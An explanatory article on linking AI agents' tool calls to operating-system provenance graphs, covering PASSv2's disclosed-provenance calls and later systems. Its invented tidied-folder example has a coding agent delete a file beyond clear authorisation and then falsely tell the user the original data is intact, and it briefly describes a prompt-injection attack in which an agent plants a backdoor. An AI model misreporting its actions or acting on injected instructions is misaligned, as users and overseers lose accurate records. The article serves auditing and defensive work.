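# Linking an AI agent's tool calls to operating-system provenance graphs

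## What does an operating system's record of an agent's activity leave out?

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model act on a computer. A surrounding program, the agent framework, treats certain parts of the model's text as requests to edit files, run commands or call other services, and carries them out. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code work this way. The framework may log what the model requested, and the operating system may log what programs did to files and network connections. If someone finds a damaged file, it can be difficult to tell which of the model's requests damaged it, because the file may appear in one log and the request in the other.

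### System calls and provenance graphs

An ordinary program uses the disk and the network card through the kernel, the core of the operating system, and each request it makes to the kernel is a system call. On Linux, `openat` opens a file, `write` puts bytes into it, `unlink` removes its name from a folder and `execve` loads a new program into a process. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026), which compares agent platforms with older kinds of system, describes the system call as the only legal interface to the kernel. Recording system calls therefore captures file activity from every program on the machine, whoever wrote it. But a program can map a file into its own memory and then change it without a system call for each change, so recording tools can only estimate when those changes happened.

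Because a long list of system calls is hard to use, researchers usually turn it into a provenance graph. Its nodes are things such as processes, files and network sockets, and its edges record which of them depended on or derived from which. The common vocabulary comes from the *PROV Model Primer* (2013), published by the web's standards body, the World Wide Web Consortium. In PROV, a thing such as a file is an "entity", something that happens over time, such as a running process, is an "activity", and the two basic edges are "used" (the process read the file) and "was generated by" (the process wrote it). Edges point back in time, so following them from a file leads through its history, and following them in reverse leads to everything the file later affected. PROV also has "agents", which bear responsibility for activities. In an operating system's records, the agent is normally a user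 account. A coding agent often runs under the account of the person who started it, so the account does not distinguish the person's edits from the coding agent's.

Because files change, a graph with one node per file soon contains contradictions. *Issues in Automatic Provenance Collection* (Braun, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2006) gives an example in which process P reads file *a* and writes file *b*, while process Q reads *b* and writes *a*. If each file has only one node, *a* is its own ancestor. The usual solution is to give each file and process a series of versions. CamFlow, a Linux recorder described in *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (Pasquier, Moyer and colleagues, 2017), creates a new version of an object whenever information flows into it, which keeps the graph free of cycles. The slowdown is tolerable for many jobs. With CamFlow recording everything, compiling the Linux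 kernel took 442 seconds, compared with 433 without it, and a mail-server benchmark took 79 seconds, compared with 71.

Recorders can draw the same event differently. *ProvMark* (2019), a benchmark for these tools, presents three quite different graphs that three recorders made of one `rename` call. The edges in a graph also don't establish that information passed from one file to another. W3C's formal specification, *PROV-DM* (2013), warns that an activity may use one thing and generate another without the second deriving from the first, as when a painter mixes a colour that never reaches the canvas. Edges showing that a process read one file and then wrote another therefore establish only that it could have carried information across.

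Many current tools collect these events with eBPF, a Linux facility for running small programs inside the kernel when chosen events occur. The kernel checks each program before loading it to make sure it will finish and will not corrupt memory. With eBPF, these tools can watch system calls on a working machine without a modified kernel.

### Observed and disclosed provenance

Braun and colleagues at Harvard, who had built a recorder called PASS into Linux, distinguish two kinds of provenance. The system derives observed provenance from the events that pass through it, with no help from the application. A user or an application supplies disclosed provenance by reporting what it did, in its own terms.

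Observation covers every program by default, including those written without provenance in mind. But the observer has only the events, so it has to keep whatever might matter, and it will draw some false connections. Disclosure records more meaning but covers only the programs that take part. The Harvard group's example is GenePattern, a workbench for computational biology. GenePattern could record exactly which analysis turned an input into a result, but it had no reliable record of which version of the maths library the machine had used, which PASS did record. If a researcher changed an input file outside the workbench, GenePattern's history would show two identical analyses of the same file with different results, and only the lower-level record would explain why. PASS's 2009 successor, PASSv2, let applications add their own disclosed records to the observed graph.

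The false connections arise because an observer of system calls cannot tell which of a process's reads shaped which of its writes. If a process reads *n* files and writes *m*, the observer must link every output to every input, which Carata, Akoush and colleagues call the n-by-m problem in *A Primer on Provenance*. In the resulting graph, even the output of a Python script that copies one file to another depends on every Python module the interpreter loaded. Agent frameworks are especially prone to this problem because one process may run for hours, reading source files, model responses and its own settings while it continues to write.

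### From model output to tool call

In the terms of this older work, an agent framework's log is disclosed provenance. Its central item is the tool call, a single request by the model to run a named tool with given arguments. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the cycle for its Claude models. The framework first sends the model the user's message and a list of tools with the arguments each accepts. The model's reply may contain one or more tool requests as structured blocks. The documentation states that "[t]he model never runs anything on its own", so the framework runs the tools, puts their results into a new message and sends the whole conversation back. The cycle repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool.

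Each block also carries a unique identifier that matches the result to the request, according to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*. The identifier is part of the conversation, and nothing in the cycle requires it to reach the kernel, since a command that the framework starts will run without it.

The operating system's record also depends on where the tool runs. Most tools run on the user's side, in code that the framework's developer controls. Some, such as web search, run on Anthropic's servers, so the user's operating system records only network traffic.

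An agent's tool calls may be part of a plan. Many agents keep a list of steps, and a plan event is a record that the agent created, changed, started or finished a step, or handed one to a sub-agent, which is a second model conversation with its own instructions. A sub-agent may share a process with its parent rather than run as a separate program, as Wong and Chen (2026) point out in *ExecWeave*, which describes a system for combining agent logs with machine records.

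Developers often store all this in the format of distributed tracing, a technique for following one request through many services. Each span in a trace records one timed operation. In OpenTelemetry, the main open standard, a span has a name, start and end times, its own identifier, an identifier for the whole trace and usually the identifier of a parent span, which can link a tool call to the model response that requested it. When one component calls another, it can pass along the span and trace identifiers, together called the trace context. The W3C has standardised a format for this, `traceparent`. The method works as long as the receiving program reads the context and reports its own span, but ordinary command-line tools do neither.

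Entries in such a log also differ in how strong they are as evidence. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes records that the framework emits as it runs, records that someone infers afterwards, and the agent's own declarations. An entry showing that the framework launched a command belongs to the first group. The model's explanation of what the command achieved is a declaration, which the survey rates as the weakest of the three.

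### One tidied folder, two records

Suppose that a user asks a coding agent to tidy a data folder. The example is invented, including every process number, file name and time in it. The agent framework runs as process 4100 and makes three tool calls:

- **T1** edits `config.yaml`, changing a setting called `keep_days` from 365 to 30. The framework's own editing tool does this, inside process 4100.
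- **T2** starts a shell that runs `tidy.py`, a script that was already in the folder. The script reads the setting, deletes `old.csv`, which is 90 days old, and writes `summary.csv`.
- **T3** comes from a sub-agent, which shares process 4100 and is working at the same time. It runs `check.py` in the same folder, and that script rewrites `labels.csv`.

The table aligns the two records by time. It leaves out most of the reads, which would outnumber everything else in a real run.

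| Seconds | Framework's log | Kernel-level record |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | Main agent, T1: edit `config.yaml` | |
| 0.02 | | 4100 writes `config.yaml` |
| 0.03 | T1 result: success | 4100 writes `session.log` |
| 5.00 | Main agent, T2: run `python3 tidy.py` | |
| 5.01 | Sub-agent, T3: run `python3 check.py` | |
| 5.02 | | 4100 starts 4210, a shell |
| 5.03 | | 4100 starts 4220, `python3 check.py` |
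| 5.04 | | 4210 starts 4211, `python3 tidy.py` |
| 5.10 | | 4211 reads `config.yaml` |
| 5.20 | | 4211 deletes `old.csv` |
| 5.22 | | 4220 writes `labels.csv` |
| 5.25 | | 4211 writes `summary.csv` |
| 5.30 | T2 result: success, "summary written" | |
| 5.31 | T3 result: success, no output | |

The agent then reports to the user that it has built a summary and left the original data in place.

The right-hand column shows T1 as a write by process 4100. It shows the framework's routine entry in `session.log`, a hundredth of a second later, the same way. Nothing in the column indicates that the model requested the first write and that the second was housekeeping. *Towards Automated Collection of Application-Level Data Provenance* (Tariq, Ali and Gehani, 2012) identified this weakness well before there were coding agents. Operating-system-level recording treats a process as a single entity, so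 it loses the detail inside the process and introduces false dependencies. If process 4100 had read sixty files before the edit, the new version of `config.yaml` would appear to derive from all sixty.

With T2 the loss is on the other side. The framework's log holds the command, its exit status and the two words that the script printed. The name `old.csv` occurs nowhere in it. Someone could open `tidy.py` and find the line that deletes files older than `keep_days`, but that gives the rule and not the result, which depended on the contents of the folder at that moment and on an edit five seconds earlier. The kernel-level record has the deletion, and it also has the read of `config.yaml` that ties the deletion to T1. (As *PROV-DM* warns, the read alone does not establish that the setting made the difference. Here it did, but one has to know the script to be sure.)

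T3 makes the columns harder to match by eye, because its process starts between T2's two processes and its write falls between the deletion and the summary. Wong and Chen consider it unsafe to join such streams by timestamp when activity overlaps. They add that a false attribution can do more damage than an admitted gap, because it assigns one agent's action to another. Process lineage, the tree of processes descended from a starting process, helps only partly. It links the deletion of `old.csv` to process 4211, then to the shell, 4210, and then to 4100, but it can't separate the main agent from the sub-agent because both run inside 4100. In this example the command lines happen to show which agent was responsible, but they wouldn't if both agents had run `make`.

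*Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that system-level provenance omits agents' roles, the messages between them, their tool requests and the intent they delegate. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) finds that existing logs and traces cover model calls and tool calls but mainly give operators visibility, and that generic provenance graphs have no structure for representing things such as the reuse of an agent's memory. In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe an attack in which an agent reads a malicious web page and plants a backdoor while refactoring code. The application's monitor may show a successful "execute script" call and the system's monitor a shell writing to a file, and neither entry looks wrong. Their tool tries to infer the missing link between the two from outside the agent.

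Keeping both logs does not by itself link their records. Carata and colleagues note that collecting records at different layers produces "islands of provenance", and that joining them requires something like a shared identifier on every record of the same event. Such an identifier is a join key, and the edge it makes possible, from a tool call to a process or a file version, is a cross-layer link. The table has no join key, because "T2" appears only on the left and "4210" only on the right.

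### Three questions, and one mistake to reverse

The user now notices that `old.csv` is missing. Three questions follow, and each needs both columns:

1. Which call made this change? This starts from the file and goes back to T2.
2. What did this call change? This starts from T2 and goes forward to everything it touched, which here means a deletion and a new file.
3. Did the call do what the agent said? This sets the agent's account, that the original data is still in place, against the deletion at 5.20 seconds.

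Wong and Chen observe that a declared shell command does not prove that the corresponding process ran. Nor does the operating system's record show whether the user authorised an action such as a deletion. *Towards an Agent Operating System* gives the example of an agent that takes "clean up old records" as permission for a bulk delete. An instruction to "tidy this folder" is no clearer. Joining the agent's records to the operating system's can show that the deletion followed the instruction, but a person still has to decide whether the instruction permitted it.

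The answers matter most to someone who wants to reverse one action and keep the rest. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code saves copies of files before its editing tools change them, so that a user can rewind to an earlier prompt. It does not track files that shell commands modify, and with some exceptions it does not restore a sub-agent's edits. The documentation for Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents on the same software, lists much the same limits. In the example, a rewind would therefore put `keep_days` back to 365 but leave `old.csv` missing. It would reverse the only call that the framework's log describes completely, which the user may have wanted to keep.

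Rolling back the whole folder to a snapshot from before T2 undoes too much, because it also discards the sub-agent's work on `labels.csv`. To reverse T2 alone, someone needs the full list of what T2 changed (the second question) and some assurance that `labels.csv` is not on it (the first). They should also check whether anything has read `summary.csv` since T2, because anything that did may depend on a file that the reversal will remove. If the mistake was the edit to `keep_days`, undoing T1 alone would not be enough, because its main effect came through T2.

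The framework also cannot determine in advance, from the call alone, how reversible such a call is. *Towards an Agent Operating System* proposes that platforms sort tool calls into those they can reverse, those they can only compensate for, and those they can neither reverse nor compensate for, with higher authorisation required for the last group. But `python3 tidy.py` could belong to any of these groups, depending on what the script does and what is in the folder when it runs.

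Carata and colleagues point out that a record of events on a file does not include the file's earlier contents unless the system also stores old versions of the data. The graph can identify `old.csv`, the process that deleted it and, if tool calls are linked to the graph, the tool call behind that process. Recovering the file's contents requires a backup, a versioning file system or a repository to which someone had committed the file.

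## How did PASSv2 let applications add their own records to the system's graph?

The two columns of the tidied-folder example share no identifier, so matching them takes guesswork. The Harvard group that built PASS had the same problem with scientific software, whose logs described experiments while PASS described processes and files. *Layering in Provenance Systems* (Muniswamy-Reddy, Braun and colleagues, 2009) describes their solution, PASSv2, a modified Linux in which an application passes its own records to the kernel as it works. The kernel adds them to the same graph as the records it makes by observation.

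### Why names are not enough

The group had reason to doubt a simpler plan, in which every program would keep its own records and the records would be joined afterwards by object name. Under that plan, a workflow log and the operating system's records would be linked if both mentioned `results.csv`. In the Second Provenance Challenge, an exercise in combining provenance from different research systems, names caused trouble even among systems working at the same level. *Choosing a Data Model and Query Language for Provenance* (Holland, Braun and colleagues, 2008) reports that most teams' data had either no object names or arbitrary ID codes.

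Identifying objects across layers is harder because an object in one layer may have no name in another. A workflow program may treat a data set as a single object, while on disk it may be several hundred files, none of which represents the whole. A browser session and an agent's tool call have no counterpart on disk.

A file's contents can also change while its name stays the same, as when a researcher edits one of GenePattern's input files outside the workbench. Joining records by name would link the analyses from before and after the edit to the same file and hide why their results differ.

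Muniswamy-Reddy, Barillari and colleagues point out in an earlier technical report on the system, *Layering in Provenance-Aware Storage Systems* (2008), that putting both graphs into one database does not connect them either. One layer has to issue shared identifiers, and the others must use them.

### Six calls

PASSv2 itself assigns every object a pnode number when the object is created. A pnode number is like an inode number, which a Unix file system uses to identify a file regardless of its name, except that PASSv2 never reuses pnode numbers. Together, a pnode number and a version number identify an object at one point in its history.

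Applications exchange provenance records with PASSv2 through the Disclosed Provenance API, a set of six calls. Each record consists of an attribute and a value. The value may be plain text or a number, as in "type: session", or it may refer to another object, which makes the record an edge in the graph.

| Call | What it does |
|---|---|
| `pass_read` | Reads data, and also returns the pnode number and version of what it read |
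| `pass_write` | Writes data together with records that describe it |
| `pass_freeze` | Asks for a new version of an object |
| `pass_mkobj` | Creates an object that exists only in the application, such as a session or a data set |
| `pass_reviveobj` | Reopens such an object later, given its pnode number and version |
| `pass_sync` | Saves an object's records to disk even if no file depends on it |

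`pass_read` and `pass_write` replace the ordinary `read` and `write`. `pass_read` returns the file's version along with its data. If the application had to request the version separately, another process could change the file in between, and the application would then record the wrong version as its source.

`pass_write` takes the data and a "bundle", a list of records that may each describe a different object. PASSv2 uses bundles because the history of one block of data can involve several objects. For example, when a user chains commands in a shell, the output depends on every process in the chain and on the pipes between them, and the application can send records for all of these in one call. An application can also add to the graph by calling `pass_write` with records and no data.

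`pass_mkobj` lets a program create an object for something that has no name on disk. It returns a handle like the one a program gets when it opens a file, and the program can use it to attach records to the object as it would to a file. For example, a workflow program can create an object for a data set and write records connecting it to each file in the set. Someone searching the graph later can start from the name of the data set or of any of its files, whichever they know.

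### A download, call by call

To try this on something unlike a scientific workflow, the group modified links, a text-only web browser whose code was the simplest of those they examined. One of their cases concerns a user, Alice, who downloads a video codec from a site that an attacker has compromised. Suppose that a site she trusts has redirected her there. The modified browser would make these calls:

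1. When the session begins, `pass_mkobj` creates an object to represent it.
2. A `pass_write` to that object, with no file data, records its type as a session.
3. For each site Alice visits, another `pass_write` adds a `VISITED_URL` record to the session. Here there are two, for the trusted site and the compromised one.
4. When she saves the codec, the browser replaces its usual `write` with a `pass_write` that carries the file's contents and three records. `INPUT` makes the file depend on the session, `FILE_URL` gives the address of the file itself, and `CURRENT_URL` gives the page she was viewing when she started the download.

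Alice later finds that her computer is infected. She could identify the site the malware came from only through the browser's history, and the files it had touched only through PASSv2's observed records. In the joined graph, she can trace a damaged file back to the codec and then to the page that led her to it. She can also trace forward from the site to anything else she downloaded from it, and to whatever those files affected.

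The link also survives when someone moves, renames or copies the file. In another of the group's cases, a professor has copied downloaded graphs into a folder for a talk and wants to credit them, long after the browser's history has expired. A browser that stores only an address and a file name loses the connection when someone moves or renames the file. PASSv2 attaches the address to the file itself, and when a program copies the file, the observed records connect the copy to the original.

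The group also sees a security benefit, because malware that has taken over the browser would have to compromise the operating system as well to hide that it was ever there. This protects records already made, but a compromised browser could still disclose false ones afterwards.

### From the call to the disk

The browser's last `pass_write` passes through several components on its way to storage. It enters through `libpass`, a library that the developer links into the program, and arrives at the observer. For ordinary programs the observer's job is to turn system calls into records. A separate component, the interceptor, watches for a short list of them, including `execve`, `fork`, `open`, `read`, `write`, `mmap` and `pipe`. (The list has no call for deleting or renaming a file. PASSv2 could explain where a surviving file came from better than it could explain why one was missing.)

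Disclosed records enter at the observer so that it can add dependencies the system sees. In this example, the browser discloses that the codec depends on a session, and the observer adds that the codec also depends on the browser's process, a dependency it would have recorded anyway. This extra edge links the application's records to the kernel's, because the same version of the file now has both a session and a process among its ancestors.

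The analyzer next removes duplicate records and prevents cycles. The distributor then decides where to keep the records of objects that aren't on any disk, such as sessions, processes and pipes. It holds these records in memory until a file on a PASS-enabled disk depends on them, then writes them to that disk. When Alice saves the codec, the distributor writes the records of her session to disk with it. If she had only browsed, those records would have disappeared when the session ended, unless the browser had called `pass_sync`.

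PASSv2 stores its records using Lasagna, a file system that sits on top of an ordinary one and keeps provenance alongside the data. Lasagna appends the records to a log, and a background program called Waldo later moves them into a database. The original PASS wrote straight into its database, which made applications wait while the database updated its indexes, according to the 2008 report by Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues. Waldo's main table stores only each object's ancestors, because adding every new descendant to all its ancestors' entries would require updates scattered across the database. A separate index links each object to its descendants, so that users can find what the object later affected.

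Lasagna writes the records to disk before the data they describe, a rule the group calls write-ahead provenance. If the data went first, a crash between the two writes could leave a file on disk with no history and nothing to mark it as incomplete. With the records first, a crash can leave a history for data that was never written, which the system can detect. According to the 2008 report, each logged write includes a checksum of the data that should follow. After a crash, the recovery program compares the checksums with the data on disk, flags the records that do not match and lists them in a separate index, so that the user can see which data may be corrupt.

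### Versions instead of cycles

The original PASS kept a graph of all dependencies, searched it for cycles, and merged the objects in each cycle into a single node. The group could not make this work correctly in some cases. PASSv2 uses a simpler method that never needs the whole graph. Muniswamy-Reddy and Holland call this method cycle avoidance in *Causality-Based Versioning* (2009).

For each object, the analyzer keeps a list of its immediate ancestors and their versions. When a record arrives stating that A depends on version *j* of B, the analyzer looks for B in A's list:

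- If B is missing, or the list has an older version of it, the analyzer starts a new version of A and enters version *j*.
- If the list already has version *j* or a newer one, the analyzer discards the record.

PASSv2 discards most records as duplicates, because a program typically reads a large file in blocks of a few kilobytes and every block produces the same record.

The rule prevents cycles because an existing version never gains a new ancestor. Each edge therefore runs from a version the analyzer has just created to an older one, so no path can return to its start. Muniswamy-Reddy and Holland test the rule on two processes, P and Q, that each read what the other writes. Everything begins at version 1.

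| Step | Event | New version | It depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P reads file A | P2 | A1 |
| 2 | Q reads file B | Q2 | B1 |
| 3 | P writes B | B2 | P2 |
| 4 | Q writes A | A2 | Q2 |
| 5 | P reads A | P3 | A2 |
| 6 | Q reads B | Q3 | B2 |

Tracing P3's dependencies back leads to A2, then Q2, then B1, where the chain ends. Many versioning file systems start a new version of a file only at the first write after someone opens it, and don't version processes. Under that scheme, step 6 would create a cycle, because A2 would depend on Q, Q on B2, B2 on P, and P on A2.

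The cycle-avoidance rule has one exception. Some programs, such as the GNU linker, repeatedly read and write their own output file, and the rule would create a new version each time. The analyzer therefore drops a record when a process reads back something that the same version of that process has just written.

Cycle avoidance creates some unnecessary versions. Muniswamy-Reddy and Holland compared it with an algorithm that keeps a global graph and starts a new version only when an edge would create a cycle. The two took similar time on most of their workloads. But on a benchmark that applied a long series of patches to the Linux source code, the global algorithm added 89.6% to the running time, while cycle avoidance added 27.9%.

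Both figures include the overhead of saving old file contents. PASSv2 normally records that a version existed without keeping a copy of its data, but for this study Muniswamy-Reddy and Holland built a variant of Lasagna that kept the data as well. Before a program overwrote part of a file, the variant copied the old part to a hidden log, and when a program deleted a file, the variant renamed it instead. The user in the tidied-folder example could have recovered `old.csv` on such a system. Compiling the Linux kernel took 18.3% longer with the variant than on a plain file system. Keeping the old contents, without any dependency records, accounted for 11.9 percentage points of that.

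Objects that applications create with `pass_mkobj` have pnode numbers and versions, so the analyzer handles them like any other object. An application can also break a cycle itself by calling `pass_freeze`. In the slides for a talk on PASSv2, Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues show a cycle between a browser tab, which exists only in the browser, and the browser's cache on disk. The call starts a new version of the cache, which breaks the cycle.

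### The same calls over a network

Cycles also explain why PASSv2 uses one interface throughout. The group wanted it to cover files on network servers, accessed through NFS, a standard protocol for remote files. The analyzer has to run on the user's computer if that computer uses two servers, because only it sees all the relevant records, but on the server if two computers share one. A network with several computers and several servers needs analyzers at both ends, and each has to accept the previous one's output as input. They could do this because every component already communicated through the six calls.

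The modified NFS sends data and records to the server in a single operation if they fit in about 64 kilobytes. It sends larger bundles in pieces labelled with a transaction number. If the sending computer crashes after sending the records but before sending the data, the server can use that number to identify the leftover records and discard them.

Over NFS, unlike on a single machine, a pnode number and version do not always identify one state of a file. Two computers can open the same version of a file and change it independently, and each may then give its result the same new version number. Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues report that this caused no problems in their applications.

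### What neither record could answer alone

The group used Kepler to set up a case in which an input file had changed. Kepler is an open-source program that lets scientists build workflows by connecting processing steps, called operators. It could already log its activity to a text file or a database, and the group added PASSv2 as a third destination. Their code called `pass_mkobj` for each operator and recorded the operator's name, type and settings. Whenever one operator sent a result to another, the code called `pass_write` to record that the receiver depended on the sender.

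All this was simple because Kepler reported such events to its logging code. But it did not report file reads and writes, and without those the operators would have been linked only to one another in the graph. The group had to go into the Kepler routines that open and close files to work out which files each operator was using.

They then ran a brain-imaging workflow twice, with its inputs on one server and its outputs on another, and changed an input between the runs. Kepler's records of the two runs look identical. PASSv2's observed records contain the change, but they cannot establish that the changed file contributed to the output in question, because Kepler had several inputs and outputs. The joined graph has a path from the output through the operators to the new version of the input. Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues conclude that one can "determine and verify" that the change was responsible,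 which is a slightly stronger claim than the graph supports. The path shows that the changed file was used in making the output, but to show that it was responsible, one must also check that nothing else differed between the runs, such as a library. PASSv2 does record the libraries.

To search for such paths the group wrote its own query language, PQL, pronounced "pickle". Holland and colleagues had found existing languages a poor fit. SQL, the usual language for databases, treats a graph as a list of edges and has to join the list to itself for every step of a path. XML query languages assume a tree, in which nothing has two parents. SPARQL, a language designed for graphs, could not at that time follow a path of unknown length. This was a serious gap, because seven of the nine test questions in the First Provenance Challenge involved paths. PQL extends Lorel, a Stanford language for loosely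 structured data. The query for the Kepler case, with its variables renamed, is:

```
select Source
from Provenance.file as Image
     Image.input* as Source
where Image.name = "atlas-x.gif"
```

The query finds the file called `atlas-x.gif` and follows `input` edges back from it. The asterisk means "zero or more", so the query returns every ancestor at any distance, including both Kepler's operators and PASSv2's files. A user can follow the same edges forward by writing `input-of` instead.

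Such a query can return a long answer. In the 2008 report, the ancestry of one output image from a brain-imaging workflow has 167 nodes and 379 edges. The query also lists the ancestors of only one file, so the user still has to compare the lists from the two runs to find what changed. The group acknowledges that careless queries return too much and describes pruning the results as unfinished work.

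Researchers at Iowa State University had run about 400 experiments on how vibration heats cracks in metal and stored the logs in XML files. One of their Python scripts plotted heating against crack length for selected experiments, but it read every file to find out which experiments qualified. PASSv2 therefore reported that the plot derived from all the files, as would any system that observed only system calls. A Python library that tracked the script's objects could identify the XML documents used in the plot, but not the files they had come from. By combining the library's records with PASSv2's, the researchers could trace the plot to the right files and to each file's history.

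They also had to trace a bug that an upgrade to the Python libraries on one machine had introduced into a routine for estimating temperatures. PASSv2's records showed which results were made with the new library, and the Python records showed which results had used the routine. Neither set of records showed both, so they had to be combined to identify the damaged results, which were those that had used the routine with the new library.

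The disclosed records did not remove the false connections in the plotting case. The observer still recorded that the Python process had read every XML file, so a search for all ancestors of the plot would return every file. The query in the 2008 report avoids this by accepting only XML files that lie on a path through at least two Python functions, a minimum chosen because of how the scripts were written. The graph therefore contained the finer answer, but someone had to know what a meaningful path looked like to write a query that would find it.

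### What it cost

The group timed five workloads on a 3 GHz Pentium 4 with 512 MB of memory and an 80 GB hard disk. In the network tests, this machine was the server and a dual-processor Opteron was the client. The baseline was ext3, a standard Linux file system at the time. The space column gives the size of the provenance database and its indexes as a share of the data on the disk in the local test.

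| Workload | Local time, without and with PASSv2 | Added | NFS time, without and with PASSv2 | Added | Extra space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiling the Linux kernel | 1,746 s, 2,018 s | 15.6% | 3,320 s, 3,353 s | 1.0% | 18.4% |
| Postmark, a simulated mail server | 453 s, 505 s | 11.5% | 636 s, 743 s | 16.8% | 0.1% |
| Applying patches to kernel source | 614 s, 756 s | 23.1% | 2,842 s, 3,089 s | 8.7% | 3.4% |
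| Blast, a protein comparison | 69 s, 69.5 s | 0.7% | 52 s, 53 s | 1.9% | 3.8% |
| A Kepler workflow | 1,246 s, 1,264 s | 1.4% | 160 s, 164 s | 2.5% | 14.2% |

The paper lists an overhead of 11.0% for the kernel compile over NFS, but the two compile times beside it differ by only 1.0%, so one of the numbers must be a misprint. The 1.0% figure is consistent with the 2008 report, where compile times over NFS were comparable with and without provenance in the default configuration.

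Patching slowed down most because it involves many small operations on temporary files, and the disk head had to keep moving between them and the provenance log. Solid-state drives have no moving parts, so that figure may be a poor guide to present machines. For the mail server, the group attributed 14.8 of the 16.8 points of overhead over NFS to Lasagna's design. Lasagna sat on top of another file system, and both kept copies of the same data in memory. Indexes took up much of the extra space, and without them the space overhead was below 7% in every case.

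Most of these numbers measure the overhead of recording what the system observed. Only the Kepler workload included disclosed records, and it spent most of its time computing and had just 3.5 MB of data. The paper gives no timings for the browser or for the Python library, which called the system every time a script invoked a tracked function. The results show that a kernel could record provenance with acceptable overhead in 2009, but they are much weaker evidence about the overhead of an application that discloses many records.

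### What it took to change an application

According to Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues, a developer adapts an application by deciding what is worth recording, replacing reads and writes with `pass_read` and `pass_write`, creating objects for the things that matter to the application, and writing records that link those objects to files. If other programs run on top of the application, as scripts run on top of an interpreter, it has to offer them the same six calls so they can add their own records. The group treated access control on the records as a separate problem and left it to *Securing Provenance* (Braun, Shinnar and Seltzer, 2008).

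Applying the method to small programs took little time. A colleague outside the project had written the Python library, and the group connected it to PASSv2 in about 24 hours. The library wrapped chosen objects and modules. When a script called a function through a wrapper, the wrapper recorded that the call depended on its arguments and that the result depended on the call.

The Python wrappers later turned out to have gaps. They recorded function calls but missed Python's built-in operators, so the history of a value could break off in the middle of a calculation. Some library routines also rejected wrapped objects because they checked argument types strictly. To close these gaps, the group would have had to modify the Python interpreter, much as they had modified the operating system, and they left that for future work. A missing edge is easy to overlook because the graph looks the same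 as it would if no dependence existed. The observed record partly protects against this, because it still coarsely connects the script's process to everything the script read.

Firefox was harder to adapt, although it had plenty of provenance to disclose. Margo and Seltzer, in *The Case for Browser Provenance* (2009), argue that most of the metadata a modern browser keeps is really provenance. But Firefox handled page loads and bookmarks in its user-interface modules and wrote the cache and other files in entirely different ones, so the code that wrote a file had no access to the page or click behind it. `pass_write` needs the data and its provenance in the same place, and bringing them together required substantial re-engineering of Firefox's modules and the interfaces between them. The group was still working on this when the paper appeared.

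Firefox also led the group to change the interface. In the original design, an object made with `pass_mkobj` was temporary, and an application could not add to its history after closing it. That suited a browser whose sessions ended when the program did, but Firefox restores saved sessions after a restart. A session continued the next day would have appeared in the graph as a new, unrelated object. The group added `pass_reviveobj` so that an application could continue the history of an earlier object. To use it, the application has to save the session's pnode number and version with its other data.

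## How have later systems let applications disclose provenance?

PASSv2's six calls suited programs such as Kepler, whose steps read and wrote files that PASSv2 could also observe. In 2011, members of the same group connected PASSv2 to StarFlow, a Python environment for data analysis. Angelino, Braun and colleagues report in *Provenance Integration Requires Reconciliation* that the work was harder than they had expected, because the two systems defined a file differently.

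### Two records that disagree

StarFlow keeps results up to date by rerunning only the code affected by a change. Users mark each function with the files it reads and creates, and StarFlow analyses the code to find which functions call which. In the paper's example, a script reads `dat.in` and calls either `pca` or `cluster` to produce `dat.out`. The script also contains an unused function, `compare`. If someone edits `compare`, StarFlow correctly does not regenerate `dat.out`, whereas PASS records only that the script has changed, which would suggest a rerun. However, StarFlow misses upgrades to outside libraries that the script uses, which PASS records.

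StarFlow could have queried PASS's database, but Angelino and colleagues reject this as a general method because every provenance system would then need a connection to every other, or 45 connections for ten systems. With layering, each system passes its records down through a common interface and only one system accesses the database, so adding an eleventh system requires one new connection instead of ten.

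The trouble began before the script had even run. StarFlow's analysis produced the record "`main` creates `dat.out`", but no such file existed yet for PASS to link to. The record was really a prediction, and a loose one, since it listed both `pca` and `cluster` as sources when any run would use only one. The group decided that there were two objects called `dat.out`, an intended output in StarFlow and the output of a particular run in PASS. They joined the two when the script ran:

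1. StarFlow intercepts the write to `dat.out`.
2. It works back through the function calls in progress until it reaches one marked as creating that file, here `main`.
3. It adds an ordinary output edge between `main` and PASS's `dat.out`.
4. It adds a new kind of edge, called "stands-for", between the two `dat.out` objects.

Each later run creates a new version in PASS, and StarFlow can link all these versions to a single intended output. An agent's plan needs a similar way to represent intended outputs, because a step such as "write `summary.csv`" refers to a file that does not exist yet and may never exist. The plan event can't point to a file version until a tool call has produced one.

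The systems also treated versions differently. Many text editors save a file by writing a temporary copy and moving it over the original. PASS recorded each of these operations, but not that the new file was a later version of the old one. The kernel can't safely assume that it is, because someone who saves to a file called `tmp` probably doesn't mean to continue whatever was in it before. The group therefore proposes letting applications add "version" edges between existing objects. If the agent framework in the tidied-folder example saved `config.yaml` this way, the graph would need such an edge to show that the file with `keep_days` at 30 replaced the one with 365.

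An application that can add edges between any two objects can also add meaningless or deceptive ones, which the group calls "provenance spam". Their remedy is to link each disclosed record to the process that supplied it, so that readers can discount records from processes they distrust. In the example, the main agent and the sub-agent share a process, so this link would not distinguish their records. A stands-for edge establishes that two records concern the same thing, but if the records conflict, the reader still has to decide which to believe.

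### Disclosure without a modified kernel

StarFlow's users still needed PASS's modified version of Linux. Macko and Seltzer argue in *A General-Purpose Provenance Library* that few computational scientists collect provenance because most systems require them to change their tools. Their 2012 Core Provenance Library (CPL) runs on unmodified Linux and OS X, and on Windows with some limitations.

A program loads the library and calls `cpl_attach`, which connects it to a database such as MySQL. It creates an object for each thing it describes. It calls `cpl_data_flow` when one object uses data from another, and `cpl_control` when one influences another without passing data, as a loop influences the steps inside it. Programs that share a database add to the same graph.

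Like PASSv2, CPL assigns object identifiers, but a program can find an object again without having saved its identifier. It can search by the object's name, type and namespace (the application or system component that owns the object). Files share a namespace, and `cpl_lookup_file` returns the object for a given file name, creating one if necessary. Two programs can therefore attach records to the same file without their developers having coordinated.

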